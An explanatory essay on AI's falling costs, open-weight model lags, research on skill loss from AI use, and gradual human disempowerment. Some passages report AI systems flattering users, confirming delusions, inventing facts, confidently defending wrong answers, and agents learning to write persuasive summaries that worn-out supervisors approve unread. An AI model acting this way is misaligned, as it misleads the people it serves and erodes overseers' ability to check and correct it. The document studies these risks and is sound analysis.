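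That helps to explain their most dramatic example, in which the price fell much faster than the overall trend. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall. At the overall rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the pass mark as 81.25%, which seems to be the same standard before an adjustment for guessing. Someone who knows 75% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 81.25% on average.

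Other estimates differ a good deal. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI earlier estimated a 40-fold fall a year for matching GPT-4 on hard science questions, and 9- to 900-fold for other milestones. Mozilla found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens over three years, which is only 3.7-fold a year. This slower fall may be partly because GPT-4's abilities are now old, and old abilities get cheaper more slowly. Even at Mozilla's rate, a $1 task would cost about 7 cents after two years.

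Two commenters on Roodman and Bye's post raised good objections. One pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for some of the fall in price. The other wrote that the price of a benchmark score leaves out retries, supporting software and human approval. Suppose an AI does a task for $1 and an employee spends $20 worth of time checking it. If the AI's price falls to 8 cents a year later, the total falls only from $21 to $20.08. For work like this, cheaper AI saves little money until the employer checks less.

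### The best AI costs more

Getting the same result from AI costs less than it did last year, but getting the best result available may cost more. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of AI's progress on advanced benchmarks has been possible only with more expensive models, and estimate that the price of running frontier models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year. One cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk by an Epoch AI researcher, explains that these models do better on many tasks when users spend more to run them.

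Suppose the best model costs $1 a task today. If next year's best costs $3 and today's has fallen to 8 cents, the new model will cost nearly forty times as much as the one it replaced. Money buys better answers from AI, because a bank can spend $1,000 on a question that a student has to ask for a few cents. Suleyman's favourite comparison, with smartphones, therefore fails. He told Harris that no amount of money can buy a better smartphone than the one that two billion people already have access to.

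Developers' costs have also risen steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's computing spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that developing a leading model costs billions of dollars and that only five companies have been able to spend that much.

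Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on a cheap one. The frontier agents would be equivalent to 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Shared equally among 8.2 billion people, they would give each person 5 to 30 minutes of agent time a day, while agents on the cheap model would give each person more than five hours.

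The chips won't be shared equally, and the supply is growing. Still, the estimate suggests that for the next year or two, a frontier agent that works all day will be something companies buy, while a weaker one could be available to most people who want it.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

An open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Researchers have measured it in several ways.

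| Measured by | Lag | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months | General ability |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | General ability |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months | METR's time horizons |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days (177 for American models) | General ability |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cybersecurity |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Cybersecurity |

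The first two estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Its lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, is about three months further behind.

METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks frontier models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so a model four months behind can handle tasks a little under half as long. For most uses, that is a modest disadvantage. Mozilla calculated that the time horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in less than a year, but METR has since found that closed models are improving much faster than Mozilla calculated. Mozilla also campaigns for open models,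 and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

The gap between open and closed models is probably wider in real use than on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to publicly available questions. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, with about the same background information as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, though none reliably met Epoch's standards. Open-weight models struggled even with those tasks.

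Open models haven't steadily caught up with closed ones. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly survey of AI, reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026. But The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models were six to ten months behind in cybersecurity for most of 2025 and have since gained ground.

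### Running one at home

People who can download a model for free may still lack the hardware to run it. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks.

The largest open models no longer fit on such hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware. The kind of gaming card Epoch had in mind has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take 49 of them, costing roughly $120,000. Mozilla lists at least 64 specialised chips in its setup for serving Kimi K3, and describes the model as open but not runnable by most who hold it. On Mozilla's chart, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top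 open model, and the best that fits on one graphics card scores 23 points below. People running models at home therefore wait longer for frontier abilities than companies with their own data centres.

Most people can instead rent time on an open model that another company hosts. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those. Mozilla found that one open model came within two points of Claude Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price. Customers still pay for closed models, which took 96% of OpenRouter's model revenue between May and September 2025. Business Standard reports that more large enterprises have adopted closed models (73%) than open ones (57%), partly because a company that runs its own model also has to handle its security, updates and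 legal compliance.

### Learning from the leader

The short lag is surprising because most open-weight developers have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One explanation is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This lets the developer skip some of the research that went into the stronger model.

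Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the American government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

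How much copying contributes matters for Suleyman's argument. If open models are good mainly because their developers copy, they will always follow the frontier, and companies at the frontier could slow them down by limiting who can query their best models. Such limits would do much less if the Chinese developers' own research matters more. The published lags can't settle this, because a model would be a few months behind under either explanation. They do show that neither a tenfold disadvantage in computing power nor a ban in the terms of service has kept frontier abilities inside a few companies for as long as a year.

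### Models that stay inside the company

All these lags compare open models with publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's answer to the invariant subspace problem came from an internal model, so some of the strongest AI of 2026 has been available only to its developer's staff. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public 13 days later.

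Anthropic has gone further. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had delayed training its next model. The pause has no fixed length, and models already on sale remain available.

If the pause lasts, the open-weight lag will be harder to interpret. Open models could match the scores of Anthropic's best public model and appear to be catching up with the company while its staff used a better one. Rivals that keep releasing their models would limit this effect. They would also put commercial pressure on Anthropic to end the pause, unless they shared its worries about misuse.

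Computing power is harder to spread than a model, because nobody can copy a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, Stewart reports, so they have much less to spend on closing the gap. The companies with the most computing power can also run the most copies of a model, so even if everyone had the same weights, a firm that could run a million agents would get far more done than one that could run ten.

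### Answers, actions and control

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide, up from 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Alphabet announced in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two figures can't be added because many people use both, and OpenAI counts users by the week while Alphabet counts them by the month.

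Someone who asks ChatGPT a single question in a week counts as a user, so these numbers mainly measure how widely access to answers has spread. Suleyman was right that it would spread, and it did so sooner than sceptics would have guessed. But people with access to answers don't always benefit from them, as Bean and colleagues found with medical questions.

Suleyman cares more about what AI can do than what it can say. He told Harris that AI would learn to use a web browser, make phone calls and deal with other AI systems on a person's behalf, and he proposed the name "artificial capable intelligence" for a system that could do these things. AI that acts for people is spreading more slowly than AI that answers questions. A model can answer a question in a few seconds, but an agent may work for hours, so far fewer people can use one at once. An agent also needs access to its user's accounts,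 and it can do less for someone with no business to run or money to invest.

Control over AI has spread least. A company that builds its service on a closed model depends on the developer, which can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. If the company downloads an open model instead, it can keep its data private and use the same version for as long as it likes. But the open model will be a few months behind the best closed ones, and the company has to find computers to run it.

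The UK AI Security Institute warns that this independence creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because users can strip the safeguards from an open model and share copies that nobody can recall. In Suleyman's terms, a developer can still contain a closed model by shutting it down, but no one can do this with an open model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

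## What does constant AI help do to people's skills and judgement?

When AI is cheap enough to use all day, people do less of the work themselves. The comparisons so far have mostly treated a person's ability as fixed while the AI improves. If relying on AI also makes people worse at their work, they will stop improving its results sooner than they would if only the AI changed.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated industry in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, she saw that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skill and their sense of what is happening. This leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most. An operator who has to take over only once a year, for example, gets very little practice.

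Take the estate agent again, who typically misses by £20,000 against the AI's £10,000. With independent errors, the best weight on the agent's estimate was one fifth. Now suppose the agent leaves routine valuations to the AI, gets out of practice and starts missing by £30,000. The best weight falls to one tenth. If the agent doesn't notice and keeps the old weight, the variance of the combined estimate is:

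0.2² × 9 + 0.8² × 1 = 1

That is exactly the AI's own variance, so the agent now contributes nothing, although the AI hasn't improved at all.

The agent may also start looking at the AI's figure before making an estimate, and then adjust that figure slightly. This makes the agent's errors more like the AI's. If the agent is also out of practice, the best weight on their estimate reaches zero when the correlation between their errors and the AI's is 0.33, instead of 0.5. People who rely on AI can therefore lose their usefulness both by getting worse at the task and by making the same mistakes as the AI.

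### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out suspicious spots. Their 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology covers 19 experienced doctors and only the procedures they did without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

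| | Colonoscopies without AI | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and thought overreliance on AI was partly to blame. Experienced doctors are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, so if the software did cause the fall, it is more likely that they had got used to waiting for it to highlight adenomas.

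But the study can't show that the software was the cause, because nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and differences in the patients or the season may explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have done worse because they were busier. Those totals also imply that they used the software in 734 of the later procedures. If they tended to use it for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer.

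No one has clearly replicated the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss among doctors. An editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* and called the study's findings a reassuring signal.

### Programmers who learned with AI

The Polish doctors already had their skill, but beginners who use AI may never acquire it. Researchers have tested this with randomised experiments, which can show whether AI is the cause. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a set of Python tools for running several jobs at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

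The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. In the paper, the gap is instead 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points. AI users finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could be chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, the skill programmers need to find mistakes in an AI's code. An earlier pilot with 20 people also found lower scores with AI, but in the pilot the AI group was clearly faster.

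Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people with AI and sorted 24 of them by how they had used it.

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
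| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, so some people used AI and still learned as much. Access to AI lowered scores on average, but the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The experiment therefore doesn't show that asking different questions would have raised scores.

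### Students and pupils

Stanford researchers keep a collection of papers on AI in education, which held 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026. In a November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of them, about 3%, gave strong evidence of cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more likely to help students learn when it explains material or guides their practice than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently.

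The randomised experiments point in both directions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, brings together studies that tested people after taking the AI away:

| Who, and what the AI did | People | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high-school pupils practising mathematics with an ordinary chatbot | About 1,000 in the whole trial | 17% lower |
| Pupils in the same trial whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions | | No detectable difference |
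| Several trials in which people could ask for solutions or hints | 1,222 | 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Brazilian undergraduates with unrestricted use of a chatbot | 120 | 11 points lower, 45 days later |
| American undergraduates studying an unfamiliar technical topic | 211 | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| People practising empathic conversation while AI assessed their attempts | 968 | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

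The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than others while practising, so their teachers could easily have thought they were learning more. The last two rows are good evidence that AI help doesn't always weaken people. In the last one, the person did all the talking and the AI acted as a coach.

Researchers have replicated the finding that AI can raise performance at first and lower it later, in trials with different people and subjects. They have not established why this happens in some trials and not in others. Fan points out that three experiments randomly assigned the kind of help people got, but none could assign how much of the thinking people did for themselves.

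Hints seemed to protect the Turkish pupils, but Walker and colleagues describe a newer experiment in which 199 American college students scored higher with immediate answers and explanations than with encouragement and hints. An explained answer gives a student something to learn from, which a bare answer may not. The Turkish hints also drew on guidance from teachers, so the content of the hints may have mattered more than withholding the answer.

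Most of these experiments lasted hours or weeks, and the Stanford review contains no evidence on whether gains last over longer periods. AI companies' usage data can't show this either because, as Fan notes, the companies can observe millions of conversations but not whether the users could now do the task alone. Nobody knows whether AI is making people in general less skilled.

### Three ways to use the same tool

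Experienced professionals also differ in how much they hand over to AI. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) gave 244 consultants access to GPT-4 and the same business problem, which was to recommend a brand and write a memo to persuade a chief executive. The researchers didn't tell them how to use the AI, and afterwards grouped them by how they had used it, based on nearly 5,000 exchanges.

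| | Share | How they worked | Result | Effect on skill, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Used AI throughout, questioning and revising its answers | Persuasive, but less accurate than centaurs | Learned to work with AI and kept their own expertise |
| Centaurs | 14% | Used AI for chosen parts and kept control of the analysis | Most accurate, and persuasive | Deepened their own expertise |
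| Self-automators | 27% | Gave whole tasks to AI and barely changed its answers | Less accurate than centaurs and least persuasive | Gained neither |

"Centaur" has a narrower meaning here than in chess. The cyborgs argued with the AI more than anyone, but when they asked it to check its work, it sometimes defended a wrong answer so confidently that they accepted it. Asking a system to check its own answer adds little independent evidence, for the same reason that the estate agent shouldn't count an adjusted version of the AI's figure as a second opinion.

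These comparisons are weaker evidence than the programming experiment, because the consultants chose how to work. Those who were already good at the analysis had less reason to hand it to GPT-4, so their skill could explain both why they kept the work and why they were more accurate. The researchers' article ranks the groups without giving accuracy scores, and it doesn't mention testing anyone without GPT-4 afterwards. The study also didn't compare the consultants with an AI working alone. The best-supported finding is that more than a quarter of these skilled professionals handed over nearly everything, even though they knew the researchers were evaluating them.

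### Handing over beliefs and decisions

People also ask AI whom to trust, whether they have behaved badly and what to say to a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

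Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or press them into ranking economic needs above nature. It could also draft a public comment that doesn't express what they think.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They also counted conversations with signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written.

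| What the user might hand over | A severe case | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI confirms a delusion or invents facts | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | User relies on AI for moral judgements in general | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | User leaves many decisions to AI across different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

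These shares are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. A person who doesn't know a belief is false doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, and many of those users had said they regretted it.

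The study can't show how often AI caused the harm. AI most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought, and some of them would have held those beliefs anyway. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation and only from one company's product, and another Claude model classified the conversations. Its classifications came within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The share of user-rated conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the AI changed, the users changed, or different people started leaving ratings.

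### Do agents wear out their supervisors?

AI agents ask their users to approve some of the steps in a long task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who supervises an agent has to follow its plan, foresee the consequences of each step and judge the code, all faster than anyone can read. After dozens of harmless requests, the programmer starts approving them by habit. Experienced developers may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over time they also become less familiar with the code, which makes the next review harder.

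Mitchell and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, which runs through training. If a company counts each approval as a success and trains its agent to get more of them, the agent learns to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired supervisors approve. Supervisors then have even less reason to look closely.

Sharma and colleagues' ratings make this plausible, since people favoured some conversations that could harm them. But the researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common potentially harmful answers were. The test used made-up conversations with a chatbot, so it doesn't settle what would happen with agents, but it suggests that the second loop is not inevitable.

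*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment. It makes a strong case that people approve things they haven't read. Its claim that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them is less well supported, because it rests largely on studies of other kinds of AI use and on self-reports. Heydari allows that people who delegate may get less practice at doing the work but become better at supervising it.

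The proposed remedies fall into six groups:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Better choice of decisions | The agent asks for approval only where human judgement matters, and groups related changes |
| Monitoring the supervisor | Employers plant known errors and check whether the supervisor catches them |
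| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Supervisors take breaks and change tasks |
| Role design | Nobody reviews work whose approval would benefit them |

Recording a view first should help most with the estate agent's problem, because it keeps the agent's errors separate from the AI's. Planted errors would show whether a supervisor still contributes anything, which approval rates can't. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is also workplace surveillance and that users may prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much. The evidence from education is mixed. In one experiment with 42 American undergraduates, those who had to answer before consulting AI found the AI less credible than those with unrestricted access did. But Walker and colleagues also report that making students attempt a task first did not significantly improve learning.

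One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Their reply is fair for now, but it doesn't show that people will never adapt.

Employers could make the problem worse by hiring fewer beginners. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that when AI produces convincing work, managers may assume it has replaced the skill behind that work. They may then cut the junior jobs in which people acquire the skill. The firm looks more efficient until something unusual breaks and too few people understand the system. Rohde's argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. But the fall in employment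 among young workers in AI-exposed occupations is a reason to take it seriously, because today's beginners are the people who would supervise AI in fifteen years.

### Skills people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without suffering for it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't count this as disempowerment, because the person doesn't need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

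GPS also differs from AI-written code in how people check it. Drivers who can't navigate by the stars can still tell from road signs that GPS has sent them the wrong way, but programmers who can't debug may not be able to tell that the code is wrong. In colonoscopy, doctors check the software by looking for adenomas themselves, so a doctor who gets worse at finding adenomas also gets worse at catching the software's mistakes.

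Doctors may start to lose their skill at finding adenomas as soon as they rely on software, while it still misses some that a practised doctor would catch. The loss would be safe if the software were always available and so good that doctors never found anything it had missed. A hospital can switch the software off in a day, but, as Heydari points out, giving a task back to a person doesn't immediately restore the skill.

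## Who holds power if work no longer depends on people?

A hospital can retrain doctors who have lost a skill if somebody with influence insists on it. People get much of their influence from being needed. A nurse can push for better conditions because the hospital would struggle without her, and a government has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated because it depends partly on their taxes. If AI did the work, the nurse would have less bargaining power and the government would have less reason to look after workers, even if everyone still had enough to live on.

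### How people could lose power without anyone seizing it

Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people fairly well, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this isn't automatic. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems can't run without them. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. A ruler who depends on soldiers has to give orders that enough of them will obey, and an army of obedient machines would remove that limit.

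| | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want | Firms need few workers, and more of the spending comes from whoever owns the AI |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | AI companies pay the taxes, and machines do the administration and the fighting |
| Culture | People create it, and customs that ruin a community tend to die out with it | AI creates much of what people read and watch, and harmful ideas no longer need productive people to survive |

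Even the sceptical post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the last point great. Until now, a culture that stopped its members from working couldn't last long.

Changes in each system also affect the others. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical hammer manufacturer that could use robots to make its hammers and AI agents to run the office. Suppose it does so because customers want cheaper hammers. Its former workers now pay less tax, so the government depends more on the manufacturer and its robot supplier. Ministers listen to the two companies more carefully, and the companies can afford more advertising and lobbying, which affects what voters want. A new law then makes it easier for other firms to automate.

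Each AI in this scenario does what its owner asks, and the owners are only trying to keep up with their competitors. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may act on bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, a company that already profits from addictive apps could use AI to make them more addictive. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would eventually lose their influence permanently and might be unable to get even what they need to live.

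Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes the same process within a single market. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay he wrote in his own name, he imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people using AI can. If human managers only slow the company down, competition gives them a strong reason to hand over control. Ball's example applies only once synergy has ended, as Suleyman predicts it will. Until then, a firm that removed its managers would do worse than one that kept them.

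These mechanisms are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues can't show how much of a government's concern for its citizens comes from needing their work. Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest thing to a test.

### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power. A government funded by oil needs less money from its people, so it can pay for the wells, roads and ports that the oil requires and neglect the schools. Economists call the poor record of many such countries the resource curse.

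Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger version of the same effect. An oil state still needs people as officials and soldiers, and its rulers have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. Neither would be true of a state whose revenue came from AI that could also do the governing.

But oil states have turned out differently from one another. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both collected slightly more than $8,000 a person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog, who found that rulers facing a credible threat of revolt built welfare states to prevent one. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt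 would work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

Democracies are a harder test for the comparison with resource states. Drago and Laine say that we will know the intelligence curse has arrived when governments' revenue looks like that of resource states. By that measure, Norway should already have the resource curse, because it gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining. But Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

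The usual explanation is that Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for more than sixty years before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those already fairly democratic did not. Botswana's history suggests that a country doesn't need to have been a democracy for long before such a discovery. It was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1966, and it discovered large diamond deposits a year later. It has held elections ever since, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years.

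Drago and Laine conclude that few countries can copy Norway. That is fair advice for a poor country that has just struck oil, but too gloomy for the United States, which had elections and courts long before it had an AI industry. The comparison with oil states gives much more reason to worry about countries that will acquire powerful AI under autocratic governments.

Norway doesn't show what would happen if a government no longer needed its people at all. It still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and gas, and it needs Norwegians to run its ministries. Oil states are good evidence that strong institutions can make up for a partial loss of people's economic leverage, but they give no evidence about a complete loss, because no government has ever been able to do without its people.

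### Does cheap AI spread power or concentrate it?

The oil comparison assumes that a few companies or governments control the AI. Suleyman worries more that cheap AI will give small groups and individuals the kind of power that only states have had. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats concentrated control as the more serious danger. It recommends making AI available to everyone, while Suleyman fears that outcome when it comes to the most capable models.

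There is already some evidence for Suleyman's fear. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites in October 2026. Wide access to a tool can be dangerous even if very few people misuse it. If one person in a million wanted to do serious damage, a tool with a billion users would reach a thousand of them.

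Money and computing power have become more concentrated over the same period. Anyone can download a model a few months behind the best, but only a handful of companies can run millions of copies at once. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of leading AI companies consider certain new models too powerful ever to release. If their employers agree, the most capable AI will stay with the companies that made it.

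The fear that AI will help many people do harm and the fear that it will leave control with a few can both be right, because causing damage takes far less than running a society. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while governing a country or dominating an industry takes computing power, money and legal authority every day for years. So far AI has spread the ability to do harm more widely than the ability to control anything, and control matters more for who makes the decisions.

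Each danger also makes the other harder to deal with. A government frightened by lone attackers has a reason to restrict the best models to itself and a few trusted companies, which concentrates power. A government worried about those companies might want to open the models to everyone, which arms more attackers. Suleyman's idea of containment runs into this problem, because someone has to be in charge of the limits.

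### Could everyone's own agent keep them powerful?

Optimists expect cheap AI to give individuals abilities that once required an organisation. A tenant could have an AI agent check her lease against the law, find other tenants with the same complaint and draft their case. A village could use one to go through every page of a mining company's application. Many people already have the right to challenge a landlord or a company but can't afford the lawyers and analysts they would need. Some programmers already direct far more work in a day than they could do themselves.

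AI could make individuals more capable and still reduce their share of power, because companies and governments would use it too. Suppose that individuals hold 60% of a society's power to get things done, and that companies and governments hold 20% each. If AI doubled what individuals can do but made companies and governments ten times as effective, the total would rise from 100 to 520 and individuals' part of it from 60 to 120. Individuals could then do twice as much as before, but their share of power would have fallen from 60% to 23%.

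Nobody knows whether companies would gain more than individuals, but there are reasons to expect it. Companies can spend more on computing. Today a company also relies on its employees' intelligence, so a clever opponent can sometimes outwit it, but a person with a cheap agent may have little chance against a company using the best available model. A company can also design its agents to share information and pursue one goal, while individuals' agents would have to cooperate on behalf of people who want different things.

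Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested that kind of cooperation. They built 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. In some runs each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send one another messages. In others a single agent, the coordinator, acted for everybody. The researchers used up to five models in each setting. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest:

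| What the users shared | Separate agents | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 30% of the best possible result | 64% | Better than one agent for groups of 4 and 8, but not 16 |
| A queue of software fixes before a deadline | 81% of the best possible result | 92% | 97% |
| A fully booked clinic | 70.5% of urgent cases handled properly | 84.3% | 95.3% |

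In the fourth setting, a group meal order or trip booking, one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish. Across all the scenarios, the single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents. The separate agents often placed the order before reading the message containing the request.

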